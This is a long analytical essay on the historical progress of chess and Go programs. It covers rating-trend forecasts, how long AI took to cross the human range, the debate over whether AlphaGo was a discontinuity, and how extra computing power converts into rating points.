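The earliest predictions about computer chess were made without any trend to go on, and the most famous of them was far too optimistic. In 1958 the AI pioneers Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be world champion within ten years. If the best program was then rated about 800 and the best humans about 2700, programs would have had to gain 190 points a year, roughly four times the rate at which they went on to improve.

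In 1968 David Levy, a Scottish chess master, bet several AI researchers, including John McCarthy, that no computer would beat him in a match within ten years. Thompson and colleagues quote his later remark that until 1977 no program was good enough to make a formal match worthwhile. In 1978 he beat Chess 4.7, the best program of the day, by 3½ to 1½.

Levy relied on his own judgement, but extrapolating the trend would have led to the same conclusion. A program that started at 800 in 1957 and gained 40 to 50 points a year would have reached between 1640 and 1850 by 1978, when Levy's rating was roughly 2300. The forecast would have been too low, since the best programs were near 2000 by 1980, but an error of 150 points or more would still have left Levy a strong favourite. At the same rate of improvement from 2000 in 1980, programs should have caught up with him between 1986 and 1988. In 1989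 the specialised machine Deep Thought beat him 4–0.

Coles's chart is a more direct test because it included a projection. Grace (2015), in *The slow traversal of 'human-level'*, notes that Coles apparently drew it before 1993, and that the projected part, to the right of a line marked "now", turned out approximately correct. Adding his slope of 40 points a year to the rating of the 1993 leader on the SSDF list gives 2755 for 2006, when the actual leader had 2902, and 3435 for 2023, when it had 3586. After thirty years, the forecast was about 150 points too low, or three to four years late. Ray Kurzweil also extrapolated the progress of chess programs, in *The Age of Intelligent Machines* (1990), and predicted that a computer would beat the best human players by 2000. Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997.

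People may remember these forecasts because they were right. A fairer test is to take the SSDF list as it stood at a given date and extend its trend mechanically. From the end of 1985 to the end of 1996, just before Deep Blue's victory, the top rating rose 46.4 points a year. Extending that line gives the following results.

| End of year | Forecast | Actual leader | Error in points |
|---|---|---|---|
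| 2001 | 2569 | 2709 | 140 too low |
| 2007 | 2847 | 2935 | 88 too low |
| 2008 | 2893 | 3238 | 345 too low |
| 2012 | 3079 | 3221 | 142 too low |
| 2016 | 3264 | 3366 | 102 too low |
| 2023 | 3589 | 3586 | 3 too high |

The near-perfect result for 2023 is a coincidence, because slow progress after 2020 happened to offset the earlier gains. The typical error of 100 to 150 points, or two to three years, is a better guide to the method's accuracy, though the error in 2008 was more than seven years. This is still very good for a forecast made by extending a straight line up to 27 years ahead. A forecaster in 1996 may have had slightly different figures, because SSDF adjusted its scale in 2000 using games against humans.

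The trend was less useful for predicting the event most people cared about, Kasparov's loss to Deep Blue. The same line does not reach his best rating of 2851 until early 2008, more than ten years after that match. The forecast was about home computers, but IBM had built a machine specially for chess. Its engineers estimated how much hardware they needed with a different extrapolation, a rule of thumb that ten times the speed was worth 200 points. Anyone forecasting the date of the match from the SSDF list would have had to guess how much more than a home user a company would spend.

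### How long the crossing took

AI Impacts estimates that computers took about 49 years, from 1957 to 2006, to go from human beginner to superhuman level at chess. The estimate starts in 1957 because Alex Bernstein's program, the first to play full games, was given a rating of 800 for that year. If that rating is right, computers played at the level of human beginners as soon as they could play full games.

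The end date is nine years after Deep Blue beat the world champion, but AI Impacts points out that winning one match does not prove a higher rating. Deep Blue won 3½–2½, which corresponds to a lead of about 60 rating points, and six games are far too few to measure a gap that small. In 2006 the top program on the SSDF list, Rybka 1.2, reached 2902, above Kasparov's best rating and Carlsen's later record of 2882. At the end of that year Deep Fritz beat the reigning champion, Vladimir Kramnik, 4–2.

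The 2006 date is also approximate, because it depends on comparing SSDF's ratings with human ratings. At the usual rate of improvement, a 100-point error in that comparison would move the date by about two years. The 2006 date is also for an ordinary computer, while the 1997 date is for one of the most powerful chess machines built by then. Crossing human level took about 40 years for a company with IBM's resources and about 49 for a home user.

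*Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) estimates that Go programs took more than 30 years to cross the human range, from some time before 1987 to 2017. The start date is based on informed guesses by the Go programmer David Fotland and contributors to a Go wiki, because early programs rarely played in human tournaments. The end date is based on a calculation. AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, the top-ranked player, in May 2017, and by October a new version had beaten the May version in 89 games out of 100. If the May version could win even 11% of games against Ke Jie, the new one should have been able to win at least half. This assumes that rating gaps add up, which is risky for two versions of one program, but the 11% threshold is so low that the conclusion is safe. Progress across the human range was uneven, and AlphaGo covered the top of it very quickly.

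Grace had used the two games in 2015 to argue that AI usually takes decades to pass through the human range. Backgammon took about two decades instead of four, but the pattern was similar. If general-purpose AI behaved the same way, a long time would pass between a system as capable as an unskilled worker and one as capable as an AI researcher. A commenter replied that much of the gap between a chess beginner and a champion comes from training in chess, not from general intelligence. The range of human chess ratings may therefore be much wider than the range of ability that matters for the argument.

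The length of the crossing depends on where one starts counting. The SSDF leader passed master level (2200) in 1993, 13 years before reaching superhuman level, and grandmaster level (2500) in 1999, seven years before. Most of the 49 years passed before programs reached master level, which most serious players never reach.

Chess engines kept improving at about the same rate after they passed human level. The top engine on the SSDF rating list gained 51 points a year from 1985 to 2006 and 48 a year from 2006 to 2019. Programmers did not find it harder to improve their engines once there were no stronger humans to learn from or play against. By the end of 2023, the best engine was about 700 points above the highest human rating ever, a gap about a third as large as the range from beginner to Carlsen.

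### Steady progress and sudden equivalence

Andy Jones, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, used the same record to argue almost the opposite of Grace's conclusion. His essay *Horses* (December 2025) gives three examples in which, he argued, machines improved steadily but reached equivalence suddenly. The first is engines, which improved gradually for about two centuries while horses stayed in use, until the United States lost about 90% of its horses between 1930 and 1950. The second is chess, where computers gained 50 rating points a year, yet a grandmaster who could expect to win 90% of games against a computer in 2000 would lose 90% of them ten years later. The third is Jones's own work answering questions from new colleagues, most of which stopped coming to him within months of Anthropic's model Claude becoming able to answer some of them.

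The chess figures are not quite consistent. In the Elo formula, an expected score of 90% corresponds to a lead of 400 × log₁₀(0.9/0.1), or about 382 points, so moving from an expected score of 10% to 90% requires a gain of about 763 points. At 50 points a year, that takes a little over 15 years, not ten. At the 37.6 points a year found by Thompson and colleagues, it takes about 20 years. Doing it in ten years would require about 76 points a year.

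The date of 2000 is also wrong for a typical grandmaster. The SSDF leader was then rated 2607, so a grandmaster rated 2500 could expect to score only about 35% against it. The next table shows when the year-end leader's rating first implied an expected score of at least 10%, 50% and 90% against three human players.

| Human player's rating | 10% | 50% | 90% | Years from 10% to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
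| 2200 (master) | 1985 | 1993 | 1999 | 14 |
| 2500 (grandmaster) | 1990 | 1999 | 2006 | 16 |
| 2851 (Kasparov at his best) | 1999 | 2006 | 2008 | 9 |

For the master and the grandmaster, the period was about 15 years, as the formula predicts. Jones's figure of ten years fits only the very best player, and only because the final stage coincided with the 2008 jump, about half of which came from SSDF's new computer.

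His broader point still holds after the correction, because a steady rise in rating changes the scores mainly while the two sides are close in strength. During that period, the usual rate of improvement changes the expected score by about 7 percentage points a year. A grandmaster in 1980 would have beaten home computers almost every time, and the previous ten years of improvement would have made no visible difference to the results. The same player in 2010 would have lost almost every time. The games were competitive for only about 15 years of a record that covers more than sixty.

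The change is faster still if we count only who wins each match. Suppose a match lasts six games and there are no draws. A player with a lead of about 139 points has an expected score of 69% per game and wins about 90% of the matches that don't end in a tie. Going from a 10% to a 90% chance of winning such a match therefore takes only about 280 points, or less than six years at 50 points a year. Longer matches would shorten it further. Much of the public attention went to matches against the world champion, which went from safe human victories to safe computer victories faster than the scores of single games changed.

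Grace measures how long the best program took to pass through the whole range of human skill, which was several decades. Jones describes one player, who had no serious computer opponent for most of that time and then fell hopelessly behind over 15 years. Both accounts follow from the same steady trend, and neither requires progress to speed up near human level.

Jones's example of horses resembles a chess match more than a single game, because a small advantage can decide the whole result. A buyer choosing between a horse and a tractor takes whichever is better value, so many buyers can switch at about the same time. Chess ratings support Jones's claim that steady improvement can produce a rapid change in who wins. But they don't measure prices or how quickly people change their habits, so they cannot show how quickly machines will replace people in a job.

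## Abrupt improvement: the Go record and AlphaGo

Go programs also improved steadily for decades, by a little under one amateur rank a year. Then, in October 2015, DeepMind's AlphaGo became the first program to beat a professional on a full-sized board without a handicap, and within two years its successors were far ahead of any human player. People who expect sudden advances in AI often cite this as their best example. The size of the jump to the first AlphaGo depends on which earlier trend one extends, and defensible choices put it between about five and about sixteen years of ordinary progress.

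### Measuring a jump in years

AI Impacts has applied the method it used for the 2008 jump in chess to many other technologies. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) illustrates the method with the example of a metric that stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year. A new development takes it to 800. The gain of 200 units equals 100 years of progress at the earlier rate but took only five, so the discontinuity is 95 years. AI Impacts calls a discontinuity moderate if it is at least 10 years, large if it is at least 100, and robust if the earlier trend was clear enough that the new point falls well outside any plausible continuation.

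The size of a jump in years can depend heavily on the curve fitted to the earlier data. The steamship *Great Eastern* of 1858 was about 400 years ahead of its time if ships had been growing exponentially. But the British warships that AI Impacts used for comparison had been growing faster than exponentially, and a curve that fits their growth reduces the figure to 11 or 13 years. Land speed records contain no jump of more than ten years relative to one straight line through all the records, but four jumps of 12 to 25 years relative to several shorter lines fitted to parts of the data.

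AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* describes the chess jump as a bit over five years of progress, while its page about chess gives four. The figures probably differ because the top rating rose by 5.3 years' worth of points in a single year, and the lower figure leaves out the one year of progress that was expected anyway.

AI Impacts has neither listed AlphaGo as a discontinuity nor ruled it out. Its 21 case studies include chess and image recognition but not Go.

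### The record before AlphaGo

The best early evidence comes from the Ing Cup, a computer Go competition that ran until 2000. The winning program went on to play young trainee professionals, known as insei, who were about 6 dan in amateur terms. The organisers offered larger prizes for winning with smaller handicaps. Grace found that the handicap that programs needed fell by a bit under one stone a year, but unevenly. In one year it dropped from seventeen stones to thirteen, and over another three years it did not change. Some of this unevenness arose because the rules allowed the record to fall only in steps of two stones.

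computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs* puts games like these on a single scale. It counts one handicap stone as one amateur rank and one professional rank as a third of a stone, which places a 9 dan professional at 9 dan on the amateur scale. At the end of 1997, for example, three insei each gave the leading program, Handtalk, eleven stones. Two of them lost and one won, so Handtalk was playing at about 6 kyu. The scale is rough, because the human opponents had ratings from different national systems and Go servers, and the programs ran on anything from laptops to large clusters.

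In 2013 the program Crazy Stone beat Yoshio Ishida, a 9 dan professional, with a four-stone handicap, according to Wikipedia's *Computer Go*. On the same scale, that one game suggests a strength of 5 or 6 dan. From Handtalk to Crazy Stone, the best programs therefore gained ten or eleven ranks in a little over fifteen years, or about 0.7 a year.

Go programs improved unevenly. According to computer-go.info, faster processors hardly helped them between about 2000 and 2006, although chess programs could use the extra speed to search deeper. Monte Carlo tree search changed this in 2006, because a program can always use more playouts and can easily share them among processors. Zen, one of the strongest programs of this period, gained nearly one dan a year from 2009 to 2013 on the online server KGS. Its rating is much better evidence than the early handicap matches because it came from games against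 a steady stream of human opponents.

In 2011 Hiroshi Yamashita, who wrote the Go program Aya, extrapolated the trend and predicted that programs would reach superhuman level in about four years. Zen had reached 5 dan, the best professionals were at about 9 dan on the amateur scale, and programs were gaining about one rank a year, which also gives about four years. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in March 2016, so the forecast was off by only about a year.

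In between, however, progress fell behind Yamashita's line. On that line, the best programs would have been at about 8 dan by 2014. That year Crazy Stone played a best-of-five match on even terms against Franz-Jozef Dickhut, a 6 dan amateur. It won the first game by 1.5 points but lost the match. If Crazy Stone was slightly weaker than 6 dan, the best programs had gained less than one rank in three years.

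Neural networks ended the slowdown, both at DeepMind and elsewhere. Programmers began trying them in Go in late 2014. One or two people at Facebook built darkforest, whose strongest version was a solid 5 dan on KGS by early 2016, two or three ranks better than a few months before. In January 2016, an experimental version of Zen, Zen19X, was briefly rated around 7 dan, reportedly because its author had added neural networks. DeepMind announced AlphaGo at the end of that month.

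### What AlphaGo did

DeepMind trained AlphaGo in three stages. It first trained a policy network, which proposes moves, to predict the choices of strong amateurs in about 30 million positions from KGS. It then improved this network by having it play against earlier versions of itself. Finally, it trained a value network to predict the winner from a single position, using another 30 million positions, each from a different self-play game. Positions from the same game are so alike that a network trained on whole games had memorised the results. To judge a position during a game, AlphaGo averaged the value network's estimate with the result of a quick playout.

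AlphaGo won 494 of 495 games against the best other programs while running on a single machine with 48 ordinary processors and 8 graphics chips (GPUs). A version that DeepMind distributed over 1,202 processors and 176 GPUs won 77% of its games against the single machine. The distributed version played Fan Hui, the European champion and a 2 dan professional, in October 2015. Fan lost all five formal games but won two of five informal games played at a faster pace.

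Three more versions followed in two years. The table's ratings come from *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, in which Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues gave every program five seconds per move. TPUs are chips that Google designed for neural networks.

| Version | Main result | Chips for the networks | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | Beat Fan Hui 5–0, October 2015 | 176 GPUs | 3144 |
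| AlphaGo Lee | Beat Lee Sedol 4–1, March 2016 | 48 TPUs | 3739 |
| AlphaGo Master | Beat top professionals 60–0 online, January 2017 | 4 TPUs | 4858 |
| AlphaGo Zero | Beat AlphaGo Master 89–11, published October 2017 | 4 TPUs | 5185 |

AlphaGo Zero learned without any human games. It started with random moves and used a single network to propose moves and predict the winner. Searching ahead with this network usually finds better moves than the network proposes alone, so DeepMind trained the network to predict the moves the search selected and the eventual winner. It then used the improved network to play the next batch of games. Silver and colleagues report that the program overtook AlphaGo Lee after 36 hours. After 72 hours it beat AlphaGo Lee by 100 games to 0, using 4 TPUs to AlphaGo Lee's 48. The version in the table had a larger network, which trained for 40 days on 29 million games.

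The ratings are consistent with one another. AlphaGo Zero's lead of 327 points over AlphaGo Master implies an expected score of 0.87, and it scored 0.89 in their match. It is less clear how well the ratings compare with human ratings. Silver and colleagues included the games against Fan Hui and Lee Sedol in their calculation because self-play would otherwise have made AlphaGo's ratings unrealistically high. The ratings of AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, however, depend entirely on games between programs.

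### How many years ahead?

Expressing the first AlphaGo's lead in years requires choosing a starting point, an end point, a value for each rank and an earlier rate of progress. A chart from Google DeepMind (2017) shows Crazy Stone at about 1900 on the same scale, and that rating can represent the best computer play before AlphaGo.

 

AlphaGo Fan's rating of 3144 was about 1,244 points above that of the program it is compared with. DeepMind roughly equates one amateur rank on KGS with 230 points, and programs had been gaining about one rank a year there. The gap therefore equals 5.4 ranks, or 5.4 years of progress. Both programs date from about the same time, so this figure needs no adjustment for elapsed time.

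Handicap games provide a rough check on the ratings, because a program that wins almost every even game could be ahead by almost any amount. Single-machine AlphaGo won 77% of its games against Crazy Stone despite giving it a four-stone handicap, which Google Research's *AlphaGo* describes as four free moves. A score of 77% corresponds to a lead of about 210 points, or 0.9 of a rank. The distributed version also scored 77% against the single-machine version, which adds another 0.9. If the handicap counts as four ranks, the distributed version was 5.8 ranks ahead of Crazy Stone. Under the rules DeepMind used, however, a four-stone handicap is worth only three free moves, which reduces the lead to 4.8 ranks. These games come from the same tournament as the ratings, so the check is not independent, but it makes an error of several ranks unlikely.

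The earlier rate of progress is much harder to settle. The next table keeps the gap at 5.4 ranks and changes only the trend.

| Earlier trend | Ranks per year | Size of the jump |
|---|---|---|
| Zen on KGS, 2009–2013 | About 1 | 5.4 years |
| Handtalk (1997) to Crazy Stone (2013) | About 0.7 | 7.7 years |
| Zen (2011) to Crazy Stone (2014) | About 0.33 | 16 years |

AlphaGo passes AI Impacts' ten-year threshold only when measured against the slowest trend. That trend depends on two programs, three years apart, with ratings from different systems, so the jump does not seem robust. Yamashita's line, by contrast, projected that programs would match the best humans in 2015. By that measure, AlphaGo was slightly late, and the slow progress before it needs explaining.

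If Zen19X was really one or two ranks stronger than Crazy Stone, measuring AlphaGo's lead against Zen19X instead shortens it by one or two years at the KGS rate of improvement. However, Zen19X held its 7 dan rating only briefly, and did so three months after the Fan Hui match.

By a common rule of thumb, one rank is worth 100 Elo points, so the same gap would equal twelve ranks, or twelve years. In a forum discussion, *AlphaZero paper published in journal Science* (2018), one Go player replied that this rule breaks down "all over the place". The rule is also inconsistent with DeepMind's handicap games, which suggest a gap of five or six ranks.

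Even the figure of 230 points per stone seems to fail at the top of the scale. *Truth from Zero* (2017) puts AlphaGo Zero more than 1,500 points above the best human players, which at that rate is at least 6.5 stones. Yet Shin Jin-seo needed only two stones to win his 2026 match against KataGo. KataGo is a different engine and the match had only three games, but the discrepancy is large. Self-play may have inflated AlphaGo Zero's rating, or a stone may be worth many more points between very strong players. Both are plausible, and either would make it unsafe to convert the later versions' ratings into years.

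The later versions show that AlphaGo Fan started a faster trend rather than being a one-time jump. From AlphaGo Fan to AlphaGo Zero, the rating rose by 2,041 points in two years, or about 1,020 points a year, compared with about 230 points a year on KGS before. Even if half of that rise came from self-play inflation, progress was more than twice as fast as before. AI Impacts found the same pattern in some other technologies. For example, the highest temperature at which any known material superconducts rose by 0.41 degrees a year until a new material appeared in 1987, and by 5.7 degrees a year after that.

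### Few new ideas or a much larger effort?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who has long argued that AI could advance suddenly, took AlphaGo as evidence for his view. When DeepMind announced the win over Fan Hui, he wrote that it was at least a decade ahead of the trend. He later added that he had lost money betting against the speed of AlphaGo's improvement. Issawiki's *AlphaGo as evidence of discontinuous takeoff* quotes his argument, which has two premises and a conclusion:

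1. AlphaGo added only a small amount of innovation to existing AI technology.
2. Its playing strength nevertheless broke the trend.
3. Gradual progress in techniques therefore does not guarantee gradual progress in capability.

He argues that an AI system with 19 of the 20 critical insights need not have 95% of the ability of a system with all 20. Nearly every part of AlphaGo had precursors, but they don't form a smooth line on a graph of Go strength.

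The ten-year figure seems to come from expert opinion, not a fitted trend. In its announcement, DeepMind said people had believed a win over a professional was at least ten years away, and Rémi Coulom, the author of Crazy Stone, had said much the same. But experts disagreed. About a year earlier, the games researcher Michael Bowling had predicted superhuman Go within five years. The surprise at AlphaGo's win therefore doesn't measure how far it was above the ratings trend.

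Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, responded to the excitement about AlphaGo in early 2016, before the match with Lee Sedol. He thought AlphaGo was impressive and perhaps a few years ahead of reported performance, but he objected to comparing it with programs that had far fewer resources. Fifteen to twenty people worked on AlphaGo, compared with one or two on darkforest. AlphaGo's largest version used 1,920 processors and 280 GPUs, more than any earlier Go program on record, and DeepMind had collected a large set of human games for training. Brundage argued that AlphaGo should be compared with a trend adjusted for hardware, data and effort, and that it had not obviously departed from such a trend. Nobody had estimated that trend, however, so he showed only that the jump might disappear after adjustment.

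Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who expects more gradual progress than Yudkowsky, adds that Go had attracted little investment before DeepMind. On this view, large jumps are likely on neglected problems, because a well-funded team can make many overdue improvements at once. If strong Go programs had been worth a lot of money, companies would have built them earlier and the steps between them would have been smaller.

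The published results can test some of these premises. On hardware, Brundage pointed out that AlphaGo's rating ranged from about 2200 on its smallest reported configuration to well over 3000 on its largest. Extra hardware probably explains less of the 1,244-point gap than these ratings suggest. The smallest configuration was about 300 points above Crazy Stone, which would leave around three quarters of the gap to hardware, but DeepMind ran the other programs on the best configuration each supported, and they had no networks that could use 176 GPUs. AlphaGo's policy network also won 85% of its games against Pachi, the strongest open-source program, without any search, while the best earlier network had won 11%.

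AlphaGo Zero won every game against AlphaGo Lee with a twelfth as many TPUs, which makes it even harder to attribute the whole rise to compute used during play. Training compute remains a possible explanation. DeepMind used 50 GPUs for three weeks just to train the first AlphaGo's policy network on human games, and AlphaGo Zero's millions of self-play games also took a lot of compute.

In 2016 Brundage could reasonably say that nobody knew whether AlphaGo would have worked without its collection of human games. AlphaGo Zero later largely settled the question. Silver and colleagues trained two networks of the same design, one on human games and one by self-play. The network trained on human games was better at predicting human moves, but the self-play network overtook it in playing strength within 24 hours. Human games were therefore not necessary for superhuman play, though DeepMind had to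 use computing power to generate games to replace them.

Yudkowsky's premise about innovation is harder to test, because there is no agreed way to count ideas. In the most relevant experiment, Silver and colleagues changed the network's design while keeping the training games fixed. Replacing AlphaGo Lee's type of network with a residual network, a design they took from image recognition, added more than 600 rating points. Merging the policy and value networks added about another 600. Together, the two changes added about as many points as separated Crazy Stone from AlphaGo Fan. The ratings come from games between closely related programs, which tend to exaggerate differences, but the result supports Yudkowsky's claim that a small change in technique can produce a large change in strength.

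Even if AlphaGo introduced few new ideas, some of them may have been important. Google DeepMind (2026) describes AlphaProof, which helped achieve a silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, as the most direct descendant of AlphaGo's design. Someone who judges innovation by its later usefulness could reasonably reject the premise that AlphaGo contained little innovation.

It would also help to know whether progress was sudden inside DeepMind, which its published ratings can't show. Issawiki asks how many designs the team tried before AlphaGo and how good the second-best was. If there were many intermediate versions, progress would have been more gradual than the public record suggests. AlphaGo Zero's strength rose smoothly during training, but that doesn't show how its developers arrived at the design.

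There is good evidence for Christiano's premise about low investment. Grace found in 2013 that individuals, pairs or university groups had developed most Go programs, and computer-go.info lists large corporate sponsorship as a recent development in early 2016. The Go record alone cannot show whether earlier investment would have made progress smoother, but chess offers a useful comparison. Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997, roughly nine years before a program on a home computer passed his best rating, so IBM's lead over hobbyists was as large as most estimates of AlphaGo's. But laboratories had been building powerful chess machines for decades before Deep Blue, and one of its predecessors, Deep Thought, had beaten David Levy in 1989.

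Go had no comparable series of expensive machines, so the effects of a rich developer and a better method appear as one jump in its record. This fits Christiano's explanation better than the claim that AlphaGo's ideas alone broke the trend, although chess and Go are a sample of only two games. Brundage suggested that if DeepMind had started ten or twenty years later, faster hardware might have taken the same design from amateur to superhuman strength in one jump, which partly supports Yudkowsky's view.

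## What more computing power buys in rating points

A rule of thumb like the one IBM's engineers used for Deep Blue, 200 rating points for ten times the speed, can come from two different comparisons. One compares successive programs, each on the hardware of its day, to see how rating rose with computing power. The other tests a single program on a faster machine or with more time. People often quote the results interchangeably, but the first comparison also includes the effects of other changes, since a chess program of 1997 differed from one of 1977 in much more than its hardware.

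### Successive programs

Thompson and colleagues made the most complete comparison of successive programs. They fitted a straight line to the programs' ratings against the logarithm of computing power.

| | Chess | Go |
|---|---|---|
| Observations | 31 | 104 |
| Measure of computing power | Positions searched per second | Billions of arithmetic operations per second |
| Points per tenfold increase | 242 | 246 |
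| Standard error of that slope | 16 | 24 |
| Share of variation in ratings explained (R²) | 0.88 | 0.49 |
| Typical error of the line | 180 points | 396 points |
| Yearly growth in computing power | 38% | 95% |

A relation of this form is log-linear, meaning that each multiplication of computing power by a fixed factor adds a fixed number of points. For chess the line is

rating = 1,078 + 242 × log₁₀(positions per second)

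Deep Blue searched 200 million positions a second. The base-10 logarithm of that speed is 8.3, so the line gives a rating of 1,078 + 242 × 8.3, or 3,087. Deep Blue's narrow win over Kasparov suggests a rating nearer 2,900, so the line is off by about its typical error.

Because a rating is 400 times the logarithm of Bradley–Terry strength, a straight line on this scale means that strength grows as a power of computing power *C*:

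strength ∝ *C*^(242/400) = *C*^0.6

Ten times the computing power is associated with four times the strength. Doubling the computing power is associated with 1.5 times the strength, or an expected score of 0.60 against a program with half the computing power. Thompson and colleagues also fit the rating itself as a power law in computing power, with an exponent of 0.05 for both games. That exponent means little because the zero of the rating scale is arbitrary.

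Computing power for chess grew 38% a year, which is 0.14 of a tenfold increase on a logarithmic scale. At 242 points per tenfold increase, that corresponds to 34 of the 37.6 points that chess programs gained each year. Taken at face value, these figures leave less than four points a year for better software. In Go, computing power grew 95% a year, or 0.29 of a tenfold increase, which corresponds to 71 of the 84 points gained each year. However, the 84 is an average since the 1970s, while the data on computing power start in 1990.

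### What the slope includes

The regression's slope combines the effects of hardware and software, so it shouldn't be read as the effect of computing power alone. Newer programs had both faster machines and better software, and the regression has no separate measure of software. If hardware and software had each added 19 points a year while computing power grew by 0.14 orders of magnitude a year, a line through successive programs would show about 270 points per tenfold increase in computing power and fit almost perfectly. But ten times the computing power would have added only about 135 points to any one program. A high R² doesn't rule this out, because any two quantities that rise steadily over the same decades will fit each other well.

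A rough calculation from the published figures shows that this shared trend could produce nearly all of the chess slope, even if programs on unusually fast machines for their year played no better than the others. If ratings and computing power had each followed its own line over time, with no other connection, the slope would be 37.6/0.14, or 269, before allowing for the scatter of computing power around its trend. To allow for that scatter, we multiply by the R² of computing power against time, which is 0.88 in chess. The result is 236, close to the actual 242. The two regressions use slightly different sets of programs, so a match this close is partly luck.

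To remove the shared trend, Thompson and colleagues reran the analysis on differences, comparing the change in rating from one program to the next with the change in computing power. In Go, the slope fell only from 246 to 209 points per tenfold increase in computing power, with a standard error of 37, which is decent evidence that computing power mattered apart from the trend. In chess, it fell to 93, with a standard error of 55 and an R² of 0.03. The chess regression's typical error is 1,767 points, more than the gap between a beginner and a grandmaster, so it is too imprecise to show how much computing power adds to ratings. Thompson and colleagues also note that the test is severe, because programmers may need time to exploit a new machine.

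Their main argument for cause and effect rests on engineering practice rather than statistics. Engineers in these fields run experiments in which more computing power improves the results, and their employers have spent large sums on that basis. This shows that computing power helps, but not that a tenfold increase is worth 242 points. In their conclusion, they attribute the contribution to computing power together with the changes in algorithms needed to use it. The slope is a fair measure of that combined contribution.

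The near-equality of 242 and 246 is also less significant than it looks, because the two figures measure computing power differently and there is no reason to expect the same slope from both. The chess figure is based on the number of positions examined, and a program that evaluates each position slowly and carefully examines fewer of them on the same machine. The Go figure is based on the number of arithmetic operations, however the program uses them.

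### One program with more time

The confound disappears if the program stays the same and only its computing power changes. In the 1970s Ken Thompson (not the Thompson of the regressions) tested this by playing versions of his chess machine Belle that differed only in search depth against each other. Grace takes the results from a book by David Levy and the computer scientist Monroe Newborn. Each extra ply added around 200 points between ratings of 1400 and 2000. Above 2000, which Belle reached at about seven plies, each further ply added less. Levy and Newborn estimated that an extra ply needs about six times the speed, so the early gain was roughly 257 points per tenfold increase in speed. Each match lasted only twenty games, so any one rating gap has a margin of error of well over 100 points, but Newborn found a similar slowdown in a later study of deeper searches.

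Levy and Newborn also tried to confirm the figure of 200 points per ply from history. They noted that between 1978 and 1989 the best programs gained about 200 points for each ply that faster hardware added. Grace objects that crediting the whole gain to the added depth implies roughly zero software progress in eleven years, which is implausible. It also implies that the gain per ply stayed the same above a rating of 2000, although Belle's shrank there.

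Go programs based on random playouts suit this kind of experiment because the number of playouts per move is a good proxy for computing power. Grace describes two studies. In 2008 experimenters tested MoGo, then one of the best programs, and FatMan, a much weaker one. They started the two at about equal strength, with 64 playouts for MoGo and 1,024 for FatMan, and then doubled the playouts repeatedly. Each doubling added roughly 100 points in the middle of the range, and less after that. A 2011 study found the same diminishing gains when Pachi played a different program, so the flattening isn't limited to matches between copies of one engine. Pachi also gained less from clusters of computers without fast shared memory, so the same number of processors can produce different rating gains.

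A hundred points per doubling of computing power is 332 per tenfold increase. Thompson and colleagues found only 246 across Go's history, even though their figure includes gains from better software. The historical figure is probably lower because the 332 applies only in the middle of the range and because faster processors had hardly helped the Go programs of the early 2000s. Errors in the historical estimates of computing power would also make the fitted line too shallow.

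The most detailed chess experiment is in Hippke's *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* (2021), which used Stockfish 8, an engine from 2016. CCRL rated the engine 3302 at 40 moves in 15 minutes, or about 17.5 million positions per move on the reference machine. Hippke matched the engine at this speed against itself with half the time, then kept halving the time, for twelve halvings in total. The table lists his results from the least computing power to the most.

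| Positions per move (thousands) | Rating | Gain from the doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 1903 | |
| 8.5 | 2238 | 335 |
| 17.1 | 2439 | 201 |
| 34.1 | 2716 | 277 |
| 68.3 | 2802 | 86 |
| 136.5 | 2977 | 175 |
| 273 | 3030 | 53 |
| 546 | 3097 | 67 |
| 1,092 | 3205 | 108 |
| 2,185 | 3240 | 35 |
| 4,369 | 3268 | 28 |
| 8,738 | 3288 | 20 |
| 17,476 | 3302 | 14 |

A tenfold increase in computing power is 3.32 doublings. At the bottom of the table, the first three doublings add 813 points and about a third of the next adds 28, for a total of roughly 840. The next two tenfold increases add about 330 and 190 points, and the last one before the top of the table adds only 73. No single number of points per tenfold increase describes this engine. The historical slope of 242 falls between the gains from the second and third increases.

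Hippke played 1,000 games for the lower steps but only 100 for the upper ones, which leaves an error of perhaps 40 points either way on each upper step. But noise can't explain why the top four doublings add only 97 points in total, when the common rule of thumb of 70 per doubling would give 280. All the matches were between copies of one engine, which tends to exaggerate rating gaps, so the ratings at the bottom may be too low.

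A reader asked Hippke whether the diminishing returns come from chess itself or from how people tune engines. He replied that developers care about results at millions of positions per move, the range used in tournaments and in their own tests, and that nobody optimises for a few thousand. Some of the steep gains at low position counts may therefore come from running the engine in conditions it was never designed for. Where the gains level off also depends on the engine. In a similar experiment by someone else, Houdini 3, from 2013, kept gaining at least 70 points per doubling until about 4 million positions per move, while Stockfish 8 dropped below that at about 1 million.

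Engines with large neural networks follow the same pattern. In *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, Braun (2026) trained an AlphaZero-style network for 2.5 days on eight consumer graphics cards, which cost $43.20 to rent, and then varied how much it searched. Its opponent was Stockfish 13 with fixed limits on how many positions it could search, and published ratings already existed for those limits.

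| Searches per move | Rating | Gain per tenfold since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1658 | |
| 100 | 2456 | |
| 1,000 | 2925 | 469 |
| 10,000 | 3114 | 189 |
| 100,000 | 3251 | 137 |

Each rating has a margin of error of about 50 points either way, so the drop from 469 is clear, but the drop from 189 to 137 isn't. The two deepest settings also explored several lines at once to save time, which can make each search a little less useful.

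Braun also trained a smaller network, with less than a thirteenth of the parameters, to imitate the full one. With 100,000 searches, the small network reached a rating of 2873, slightly below the full network with 1,000. Extra search can make up for weaker evaluation of positions, but the small network probably needed several times as much compute during play to reach about the same strength, even though each of its evaluations took less.

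### Training more instead of searching more

A developer can also use computing power to train a program before it plays. Andy Jones studied this in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021), using Hex, a game in which two players take turns placing tokens and the first to connect their own two sides of the board wins. Hex suits such a study because its difficulty depends on the size of the board. A program called MoHex plays perfectly on boards up to 9 × 9, so Jones could set perfect play at zero and rate every other player by its distance below that.

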